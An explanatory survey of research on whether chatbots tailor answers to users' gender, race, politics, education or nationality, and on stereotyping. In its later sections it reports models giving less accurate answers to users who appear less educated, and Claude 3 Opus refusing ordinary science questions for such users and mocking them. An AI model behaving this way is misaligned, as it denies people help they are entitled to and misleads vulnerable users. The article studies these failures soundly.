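# Whether language models tailor answers to users' sociodemographic characteristics, and the risk of stereotyping

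## How a chatbot can know who is asking, and what counts as tailoring

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer the same question differently for two people because something in the text indicates who is asking. Much of the research on this concerns sociodemographic characteristics, such as age, gender, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, education and income. The hope is that a chatbot will fit its answer to the person, but it may instead rely on a stereotype, a generalisation about a group applied to one of its members regardless of what is known about that person.

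In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) start with the example of two users who ask what colour a football is, one spelling the word "color" and the other "colour". The first spelling suggests an American, whose football is brown, and the second suggests someone British, whose football is typically black and white. A model that responds to the spelling can give each user a short answer that fits, instead of having to mention both balls.

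The spelling here is an identity cue, meaning any text that signals a user's group to the model. The American could also have given an explicit cue by writing "I live in Ohio" in the question or in a profile that the chatbot stores. Profile-based personalisation is tailoring to attributes that the model has been given explicitly, while implicit personalisation is tailoring to attributes that it has to infer from spelling, dialect, topics or interests. A person can read a profile and correct it, but a guess from spelling leaves no entry to delete. Names involve both explicit information and inference, because the user supplies the name but the model has to infer gender or ethnicity from it.

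### What the main assistants pass to the model

A language model can get information about a user only from its training and its context window, which is the material it processes when it writes a reply. Products personalise mostly by adding material to that window.

Custom instructions are the most direct way for users to tell a chatbot about themselves. A ChatGPT user writes a note about themselves and how they want answers, up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the note applies to every chat at once. Software developers get a similar effect with a system message, which contains instructions placed before the conversation. An experimenter can also use a system message to give a model an invented profile.

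Memory goes further, because the user doesn't have to write anything down. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT may also use the account name if the user lets it refer to the chat history. When the feature launched in April 2024, it mostly saved what people asked it to save. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from old conversations. The current version, announced in OpenAI's *Dreaming* in June 2026, is built around that process and is meant to pick up "implicit preferences", among other things. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions from then on.

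Anthropic's Claude saves notes by topic as the user chats, and does so by default on individual plans. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity unless the user switches such topics on, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history. These limits apply only to storage, so if a user mentions her religion in a message, the model still has that information for the rest of the chat. The notes Claude keeps about a person's job and the people and places in their life can also hint at the groups they belong to.

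Google's Gemini can draw on past chats, written instructions and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes this as a beta for adults that is rolling out worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. According to Venkatachary's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026), one person's mail and photos far exceed what even a very large context window can hold, so the system searches for items relevant to the request and adds only those to the window.

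Venkatachary also describes errors. If a user likes coffee shops, the system can plan a trip to Australia around them. After one email about a job, it can keep mentioning that the user is a software engineer. In Google's testing, it also attributed relatives' tastes to users. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photographs from a golf course but doesn't care for golf and was there for a son. Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Still, these examples blur the line between the two routes, since a stored profile may itself contain many guesses.

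OpenAI has built a system specifically to infer one sociodemographic characteristic, age. In January 2026, it began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors, according to Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. The estimate can count against an adult date of birth that the user gave at sign-up. The system moves accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens, which opened on 19 August 2026 according to Koh's *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026). This version reduces graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with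 a live selfie or an identity document.

This tailoring is deliberate, since OpenAI had argued beforehand that ChatGPT should answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult. It is also unusually visible, because the account settings display the age category and there is a procedure for disputing it. When a language model responds to the spelling "colour" in the middle of a chat, the user is not shown how they have been categorised and has no procedure for disputing it.

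ChatGPT offers unpersonalised temporary chats, and Google lets Gemini users regenerate a reply with "Try without personalization". Both options remove stored information but leave the spelling, dialect and topic of the question unchanged.

### Implicit personalisation and the counterfactual test

Jin and colleagues define implicit personalisation as a two-step process in which the model infers a user's background from how the user poses a question, then tailors the response to that background. Evidence that models infer users' backgrounds accurately is not enough to show that they tailor, because a model might distinguish British from American writers perfectly and still answer them alike.

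The definition has a mathematical form. A question carries a meaning and may also reveal a background, $B$. The response, $Y$, always depends on the meaning. Implicit personalisation occurs if it depends on the background as well, which is to say if there are two backgrounds $b_0$ and $b_1$ for which

$$P(Y \mid do(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid do(B=b_1)).$$

The $do$ means that the experimenter sets the user's background instead of observing it. Comparing the answers that real Americans and real Britons get would not show whether the model tailors them, because the two groups ask about different things and would get different answers even from a model that didn't use their backgrounds.

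In 2024, Jin and colleagues thought research could not yet locate a user's inferred background inside a model and change it there, though linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, have since made some progress. They instead changed the text, using a counterfactual test in which researchers ask the same question many times, change only the identity cue, and compare the answers. For their first experiment, they assembled 1,650 questions that call for different answers in the two countries, had GPT-4 add words that hint at the user's country, such as "metro", and then swapped each word for its counterpart, such as "tube". All seven models they tested, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, gave answers that differed by more than the researchers' threshold. Those models date from 2023 and are several generations old.

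Changing only the cue is difficult. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues asked for essays using prompts in standard American English, African-American English and the English of second-language learners, with GPT-4 again doing the rewriting. One of the original prompts ends with an instruction to use specific reasons to support the answer. In the African-American English version, this became "Why you say that?" If the resulting essay gave weaker reasons, the cause might be the lost instruction rather than the dialect. The rewritten prompts in that dialect were also longer, averaging 113 words against 96.

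Answers can also differ by chance. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one person who asks the same question twice can get two different answers. A single pair of answers is therefore enough to show tailoring only when the difference is blatant. In OpenAI's *Dreaming* announcement, for example, a request for help with a trip to Singapore gets a standard tour of the sights without memory, but with memory it gets a plan built around wildlife photography, air conditioning and quiet dinners. If one user's suggested salary is 2 per cent lower, or one reply sounds a little cooler, researchers need to collect many answers for each cue and check whether the two sets differ from each other more than the answers within each set do. The paired answers in the British and American experiment had average similarity scores of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. Judging how much of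 the difference comes from the user's background requires comparing those scores with the similarity of two answers to the same question, which would also be below 1.

It also helps to have a no-cue baseline, the answers the model gives to the same question when it is told nothing about the user. If two groups get different answers, the baseline shows which group's answers changed. The baseline question can still contain cues, since even the spelling of "colour" in "What colour is a football?" can hint at where the user is from. When a question in English has no other cue, the model may also answer for whatever user it treats as its default.

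### A detectable gap and a large one

After collecting the answers, researchers usually calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as big as the one observed. For answers with numerical scores, Jin and colleagues use a permutation test. They average the differences within each pair, then flip the sign of each difference at random and average again, repeating this thousands of times if necessary. If the cue had no effect, the flipped averages should look much like the real one. The p-value is the share of flipped averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

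A test of statistical significance checks whether a gap between groups exists, but a gap can exist and still be too small to matter. In an invented example, a chatbot's answers are marked out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Researchers collect 20,000 answers for each of two groups, and the averages are 80.0 and 79.5. That half-point gap is about five times its standard error, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. Yet a randomly chosen answer from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group only about 51 per cent of the time. If there were only ten answers for each group and the averages were 80 and 72, the gap would be sixteen times as large but would not be statistically significant at the conventional 5 per cent level.

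An average drop of half a point could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one answer in a hundred is fifty points worse and the rest are unaffected. The difference hardly matters for dinner recipes, but when the advice is about a drug dose or an eviction notice, researchers ought to look for the one answer in a hundred that is much worse.

The essay experiment is an example of this confusion. An automated scorer graded essays that seven models wrote for 518 prompts, and Jin and colleagues concluded that only Alpaca treated the three kinds of English differently. But six of the seven models, including GPT-4, meet their stated criterion of any comparison with a p-value below 0.017, a threshold made stricter because each model faced three comparisons. Their conclusion makes more sense as a judgement of size, since Alpaca's largest gap was 1.11 points and no other model's exceeded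 0.32. It is safer to say that most of these models responded to the style of English, but by small amounts on that scorer's scale.

### Four outcomes that look alike in the data

Even if a test finds a large difference, that difference could be any of several things. Suppose two people ask a chatbot to plan a week of dinners.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot for a cheap, balanced meal plan. If one has mentioned a gluten allergy and her plan leaves out wheat, that is a useful adaptation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of why someone might let Claude remember sensitive topics. If instead one person gets lentil soup on Monday and the other gets roast chicken, but both plans are cheap and balanced, the answers are equally good and neither person has lost anything. A comparison of the wording would still flag the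 difference.

If two users make the same request and one gets quantities and a shopping list while the other gets three vague lines, the second user has received a worse answer. Jin and colleagues measured a difference in quality in their third experiment, though the cue was a belief rather than a demographic attribute. The user first stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or that it is flat, and then asked an unrelated factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. Users who stated a false belief were more likely to get a wrong answer. GPT-4 answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly after a true belief and about seven points fewer after a false one. For the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy fell by more than nine points, from 71 per cent.

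A chatbot might give a woman whose name looks Indian a meal plan of seven vegetarian curries, though she has said nothing about what she eats. This answer applies a stereotype, even if the recipes are excellent. A grader who scores the plan for nutrition and clarity would find no fault with it. To catch the problem, someone has to check what the answer assumes about the user and whether she gave any grounds for it. A stereotyped answer can also be less useful, as it would be here if she dislikes curry.

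The same change to an answer is often called personalisation by some and bias by others. Jin and colleagues describe one line of research that infers users' demographics to improve a system's performance, and another that treats such inferences as a source of bias against underrepresented groups. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge an answer across a whole group or for each person in it. If users who write "colour" ask about a football, an answer that describes a black and white ball may well be right for most of them. But Canadians also write "colour", and Canadian football uses a brown ball, so for a Canadian the answer rests on a wrong assumption about where they come from. If the Canadian has already mentioned Toronto and the answer still describes a black and white ball, it meets the definition of a stereotype.

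Besides accuracy, Jin and colleagues propose three tests for judging whether to tailor an answer, each from a school of moral philosophy. The first is whether the tailored answer does more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period. The second is whether using this attribute for this purpose breaks a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination. The third is whether people would accept the practice if they discussed it openly, and whether users have been told about it and asked for consent. Tailoring based on a correct guess can still fail the second and third tests. Researchers disagree over whether a hint can ever justify tailoring or whether the user must state the attribute plainly.

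Removing every cue about the user still would not make a chatbot neutral. Jin and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model does not adapt its answer in a case where adapting would have been ethical. For example, a model that answers "brown" to everyone who asks what color a football is gives all users the same answer, but assumes they are all American.

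## Changing only the user's name: OpenAI's test of ChatGPT

When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite essay prompts in another dialect, some of the instructions changed too. A stored first name avoids this problem because it is separate from the request, so researchers can repeat the request word for word under a different name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this with about a million real requests to ChatGPT. The study was OpenAI's test of its own product.

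First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research on biased algorithms looked at third-person fairness, which means fairness towards people whom a system ranks or selects, such as loan applicants. That research often used names too. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback than those with names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

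At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats, and the name was the most common single entry in its memory.

### How the test worked

ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote the private requests in English between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a research assistant, partly so that fewer people would have to read private chats. It helped sort the requests into nine domains, such as employment, health and travel, and 66 tasks within them, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, then wrote new answers.

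The researchers compared female names with male ones, and Asian, Black and Hispanic names with white ones. In the racial comparisons they kept gender the same, so a Black woman's name was compared with a white woman's. They drew two names at random for each group and request, which gave four pairs of answers for every comparison. They gave the model the name either as a saved memory or as a custom instruction such as "My name is Ashley".

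The researchers checked whether one group got worse answers by having GPT-4o score answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and by comparing how often ChatGPT refused each group's requests. To find harmful stereotypes, they had GPT-4o read two answers to the same request and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a stereotype.

Neither check would find a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, so the researchers gave GPT-4o small batches of paired answers and asked it to propose short descriptions of how they differed, such as "uses simpler language". GPT-4o merged the duplicates and checked every pair against the remaining descriptions. The researchers kept the descriptions that fitted one group's answers significantly more often, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested, and called them "axes of difference".

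### Removing stereotypes that arise by chance

In one public request, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Ashley gets classroom projects and Brian gets circuits, the difference could be chance even though it looks like a stereotype, because ChatGPT might have given Ashley the circuits on another try.

The researchers deal with this by calculating two rates, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose ChatGPT suggests education projects to 60 per cent of users with women's names and 50 per cent of users with men's names, and engineering projects to the rest. If we pick one answer at random from each group, the forward rate is the chance that the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The reverse rate is the chance of the opposite pairing, which is 0.4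 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. In the other half of the pairs, both people get the same kind of project.

The net rate is 30 minus 20, or 10 per cent. If the name had no effect and both groups got education projects half the time, the forward and reverse rates would each be 25 per cent and the net rate would be zero. For a request $x$, the measure is

$$h(x) = h_F(x) - h_R(x),$$

where $h_F$ is the forward rate and $h_R$ the reverse rate. Eloundou and colleagues then average $h(x)$ over many requests. When there are only two kinds of answer, as here, the net rate always equals the gap between the two groups' shares, in this case 60 minus 50.

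The net rate is an average, so a low rate can hide a much larger shift on a few requests. Requests where the answers run against the stereotype would also offset those where they follow it, though the researchers rarely saw negative scores. The measure compares the two groups only with each other, without a baseline of answers given with no name, so it can't show which group's answers the name changed.

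When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid which group had received each answer and had GPT-4o work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first answer.

### What changed with the name

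The researchers found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race when they tested GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, on a random sample of English chats.

Harmful gender stereotypes appeared at a net rate below 0.1 per cent in random chats. The rates varied widely by task and were highest in the most open-ended tasks, especially writing stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2 per cent on stories, while the other five stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Across the tasks, GPT-4o mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its forward rate. The two rates would have been about equal if the flagged pairs had come from chance alone, so the name did affect responses, though rarely.

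The rates were about twice as high when the name was in a saved memory as when it was in a custom instruction, although the same tasks scored high either way. One possible reason is that OpenAI wrapped custom instructions in a standing message, in which it told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly related to it.

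GPT-4o generally identified fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, except in restaurant recommendations. For example, a user with an Asian-sounding name might get an Asian restaurant, although a name is weak evidence of what food someone wants. The researchers also compared men's and women's names within each racial group and found that harmful gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones.

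There were more axes of difference, but they were very faint. When GPT-4o compared GPT-4o mini's answers to men and women, it judged the woman's answer to be in simpler language 52.1 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Answers to women were also slightly more concise and slightly more likely to offer generic solutions, while answers to men had a little more context and more specific examples. Stories for women more often had a female main character, and stories for men had a slightly darker tone. The test found no axis of difference between answers to Black and white names in the overall sample.

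Simpler language and more generic solutions could make answers slightly worse, which would not fit well with the finding that quality was equal. But people often disagreed with GPT-4o about which answer was simpler. In one pair of grammar corrections, GPT-4o was certain that the first used simpler language, while human raters leaned slightly towards the second. Eloundou and colleagues expect that human judgements would be even closer to 50 per cent than GPT-4o's, and they treat this part of the study as a proof of concept.

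### Before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI uses supervised fine-tuning to train its models on examples of how to follow instructions, and then reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers it prefers. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models from just before reinforcement learning with their finished versions, on 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models.

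One of the researchers' examples is the question "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers point out that one pair of answers is weak evidence, but the example illustrates how the gap can shrink. Once a model understands the question and answers it correctly, the name has less scope to affect the reply.

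OpenAI may have added other measures against bias after the fine-tuning stage, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A low bias score also doesn't by itself make a chatbot good, since the researchers note that a chatbot that never replied would have no name bias.

### How far the low rates reach

Almost every figure in the study depends on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers compared its ratings with those of people recruited online. For gender they used 50 pairs of answers, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates for gender therefore have much better support than the low rates for race.

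The researchers also tried models from Meta and Anthropic as raters and concluded that these did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic and white names, the agreement between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and people was 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure. The samples were small, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Even so, GPT-4o seems a poor choice of rater for that comparison, and another model might have given a different rate.

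Only about 30 per cent of the requests fitted one of the 66 tasks, so the breakdown by task leaves out most of what people ask, although the overall rate of below 0.1 per cent comes from a sample of all requests. The researchers also replayed only the first message of each chat, so the test can't detect differences that build up over a long conversation. Later messages couldn't easily be replayed, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else next.

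A name is also a fairly weak cue. Models associate names with gender, race, religion and age to varying extents. People from different groups also tend to write differently and ask about different things, but the test deliberately holds wording and topic fixed, so it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT tailors its answers to those differences. All the requests were in English and the name lists drew largely on American sources, so the test doesn't establish how ChatGPT treats names in other countries.

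OpenAI can't release its users' private requests, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study exactly. But it published the message that carries custom instructions, which outside researchers can use to run the same kind of test on their own prompts. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies that build models study how their development choices affect fairness, or at least reveal enough for outsiders to do so.

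### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI has continued to test for name bias and publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, describes a changed test. The user now gives a typically male or female name in the chat, with a line such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", and after the model's greeting asks for something like a fairy tale. The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced especially high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers these about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten before publishing it.

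The table gives the published figures as percentages, with the division undone. The first three rows come from the 2025 card, and the other four from the card OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Model | Published figure | Result on the hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| o3 | 0.6% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 0.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.0% | 10% |
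| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 11% |

All of these are higher than the 0.1 per cent from 2024, but they don't show that ChatGPT has become more biased, because the name is now given in a different way, the requests are much harder, and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. The rise between the two cards is also difficult to interpret, because OpenAI describes the measure in nearly the same words in both but calls it "net_bias" in one and "harm_overall" in the other. In the 2026 card, OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two.

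Still, the figures have not improved steadily. On requests known to bring out gender stereotypes, GPT-5.5's net rate is about 11 per cent, so post-training has reduced this bias without removing it. The test may also miss weaknesses specific to newer models, because its requests are ones that GPT-4o mini handled badly. It covers only gender, so it doesn't show whether racial stereotypes have become more or less common.

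### Political profiles in ChatGPT

A user's profile can contain more than a name. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT from outside OpenAI, through ordinary accounts. They created two user profiles, one with opinions typical of Republican voters in the United States and one with opinions typical of Democratic voters. Each profile stated four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. The researchers entered the opinions as custom instructions in one version of the test and built them up through ChatGPT's memory in another. An account with no profile served as the baseline.

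ChatGPT saved none of the opinions to memory when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they discussed each topic with it instead. This eventually worked for the Democratic user. For the Republican user, ChatGPT kept offering counterarguments on diversity programmes and vaccination, and it saved those two opinions only when the researchers told it to remember them.

They then asked eight questions, each in a new chat. When they asked how to improve America, GPT-4o's suggestions with the Republican custom instructions included completing border barriers, supporting local school choice and setting term limits for Congress. With the Democratic instructions, it suggested funding public schools, making voter registration automatic and investing in clean energy. When they asked for the world's three biggest problems, GPT-4o listed climate change first for the Democratic user,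 with both memory and custom instructions, and for the account with no profile. For the Republican user, it listed climate change third with memory, as part of environmental degradation, and left it out with custom instructions.

Answers to factual questions showed less of this. Those about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone. The choice of news stories varied widely, but it varied just as much when the same account asked again on another day.

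Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how similar the answers were by dividing the number of distinct words two answers share by the total number of distinct words in the two. On average, the answers given with Democratic custom instructions were closest to those given without a profile, at 0.32, while the two Republican versions scored 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default. But the two Republican versions scored only 0.23 when compared with each other, slightly lower than the Republican and Democratic memory versions did. The study mostly collected one answer per question and profile, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

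The content of the answers is stronger evidence than the word counts. The suggestion of border barriers is unlikely to have appeared by accident, and it fits a wider pattern across the questions about values and policy. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and OpenAI found 30 per cent less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). However, a model could show less political bias on average and still adapt its answers to each user's politics.

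Stronger tailoring is unsurprising here because these users had stated opinions, whereas the users in OpenAI's test had given only a name. A user who opposes abortion might welcome an answer that takes this into account. But the Republican user had said nothing about immigration. To suggest border barriers, ChatGPT had to infer a view on immigration from four opinions that usually accompany it, and many people who hold those four opinions disagree with their party about the border.

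## Users described as foreign, less educated or weak in English: accuracy, refusals and tone

The two political profiles in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test changed ChatGPT's policy suggestions but hardly affected its answers to factual questions. Profiles that describe a user's schooling, English or nationality can affect factual answers too. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions and checked whether three models still picked the right answer. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which are now several generations old. The study was first posted in June 2024, and the 2026 version covers the same models.

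### Four biographies and two sets of questions

The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which can lead a model to repeat a common misconception. They gave the model a biography and a question and told it to choose one of the answers, without saying whether to take the biography into account. The no-cue baseline was the question without a biography.

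Four of the biographies combined high or low education with native or non-native English. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who calls her English "not so perfect". Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei writes in broken English and comes from a small village in Russia, where he fishes, repairs cars and listens to folk music.

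On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for Jimmy and Alexei than with no biography. On SciQ, only Claude did clearly worse for both men. But Jimmy differs from Sharon Williams in dialect, job and hobbies as well as education, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. GPT-4 also wrote most of the biographies, when asked for someone "very uneducated", and the researchers acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe.

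To isolate the effect of education, they made two pairs of biographies, one American and one Iranian, with very similar wording and identical hobbies within each pair. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
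| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, and no lower for the educated Iranian than for the educated American. If the two effects added up, it would have scored about 92 per cent for the less educated Iranian. It actually scored 69 per cent, so nearly all of the loss came from the combination of low education and being Iranian.

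GPT-4's scores hardly changed, which suggests that its earlier losses for Jimmy and Alexei were partly due to dialect or other details. Llama's SciQ scores fell sharply for every user and were lower for the well-educated American than for the less educated one. That looks more like an effect of including any biography in the prompt than a penalty for low education. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) similarly found that Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower on a general knowledge test when given a simulated user's profile or chat history, whoever the user was.

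Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared men and women from the United States, Iran and China, adapting real biographies of doctoral students for the educated users. Compared with no biography, Claude scored about three to four points lower on SciQ for the two educated Iranians and almost the same for the other educated users, and it scored higher on TruthfulQA for the educated Chinese users. For less educated users, its SciQ scores were about 92 per cent for the Americans, 84 for the Chinese and 80 for the Iranians. GPT-4 lost two or three points on SciQ for less educated users from all three countries. Claude was also slightly less accurate for women than for men, although each pair of male and female biographies differed only in the name.

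The researchers report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but Llama scored 67 per cent on SciQ with the invented biography of an educated American and about 90 per cent with the two based on real students. The size of any gap in this study therefore depends heavily on how the biography was written.

### Refusals and condescending replies

A model could also lose a point by declining to choose an answer. Claude 3 Opus did this on 3.6 per cent of questions with no biography, 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent for educated foreigners, but 10.9 per cent for less educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. They refused less than 2 per cent of the time in every group, and slightly less often with a biography than without one.

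One SciQ question is which type of bomb releases a much larger fraction of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Without a biography, Claude answered that it was a nuclear bomb and explained why. When the prompt included the Russian villager's biography, Claude declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing, nature, folk music or travel.

When asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told one less educated user that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or life in a Russian village, and recommended a doctor. Safety rules about weapons can't explain this refusal. Claude answered the same question correctly for all the other users, including the neuroscientist from Boston. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list the reply among the refusals to Iranians, so either the label is wrong or Claude got the country wrong. Claude also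 refused to discuss other subjects with less educated Iranian or Russian users, including nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The researchers also read the refusals and marked condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in 43.74 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in less than 1 per cent of its responses to educated users and of the other models' responses. MIT News' *Study*, a summary from February 2026, describes the 43.74 per cent as a share of the refusals, which would make it less than 5 per cent of all Claude's replies to less educated users. But some of the published examples do answer the question, so it isn't entirely clear whether the researchers counted only refusals.

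### Possible explanations

Perez and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022, when models answered TruthfulQA less accurately for "very uneducated" users. They called it "sandbagging", a word that now more often means a model deliberately doing badly on a test. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with other models and reasoning tests. Accuracy fell by about 1 per cent on average whether the user's biography described them as educated or uneducated, and the difference between the two was not significant. The average could still hide a large drop in one model.

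One explanation is that models imitate their training text. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), a question written like a textbook may get an answer of textbook quality, while one with typos and poor grammar may get the kind of answer that such questions tend to get online. Another explanation is that models learn from people who rate their answers during training. If raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs, a model may learn to give misconceptions to users who seem uninformed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that this training may teach models to withhold an answer to avoid misleading the user.

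If the rater explanation is right, the losses should be largest on questions where there is a misconception to confirm. This roughly matches the results for GPT-4 and Llama, which did significantly worse for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions that target models' weaknesses. But the imitation explanation predicts the same pattern, because misconceptions are also common in training text. Neither explanation fits Claude as well, since its largest loss was on ordinary science questions. Comparing each model before and after it learned from human ratings, as OpenAI did in its test of names, would help to separate the two explanations, but this study includes only finished models.

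Claude refused educated foreigners about as often as it refused users with no biography, which suggests it wasn't simply wary of Iranians or Russians. Nationality had most of its effect when the user also had little education. The tables don't separate wrong answers from refusals for each biography, so it's unclear how much of the 26-point drop for the less educated Iranian came from Claude withholding answers.

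Some replies suggest that Claude may instead have treated the biography as a role to play. Asked how to invest and be sure of beating inflation, it began with a stage direction, "speaks in simple, broken English", and then described life in "my village". Asked about the amniotic egg, it wrote about "my schoolin'" and its skill at repairing cars. If Claude was answering as Alexei or Jimmy, the low scores partly reflect its portrayal of what such a man would know. That would still be stereotyping, but it would be a different error from giving Alexei a worse answer to his own question. Repeating the test with a sentence that identifies the biography as the user's would help distinguish the two errors.

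### Prompts from people who learned English later

GPT-4 generated Alexei's broken English to imitate a Russian villager's writing. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) instead collected more than 12,000 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. For many of the tasks, participants saw the answer the model was supposed to give and wrote a prompt to elicit it.

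On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time for native speakers and 93 per cent for non-native speakers. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Two of the other four models also did slightly but significantly better for native speakers. On the one subjective task, inferring the star rating from a food review, GPT-4o scored 84 per cent for non-native speakers and 77 per cent for native speakers. Native speakers' prompts more often led it to guess too high a rating. Most participants reported a very good command of English, so the study can't show how well the models work for people who struggle with it.

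The researchers then told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, and sometimes gave the wrong label. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 87 per cent of the non-native speakers' prompts correctly when they were labelled "native" and 63 per cent when they were labelled "non-native". Its accuracy on native speakers' prompts also fell to 63 per cent when they were labelled "non-native". Since the prompts were the same, the label caused the drop.

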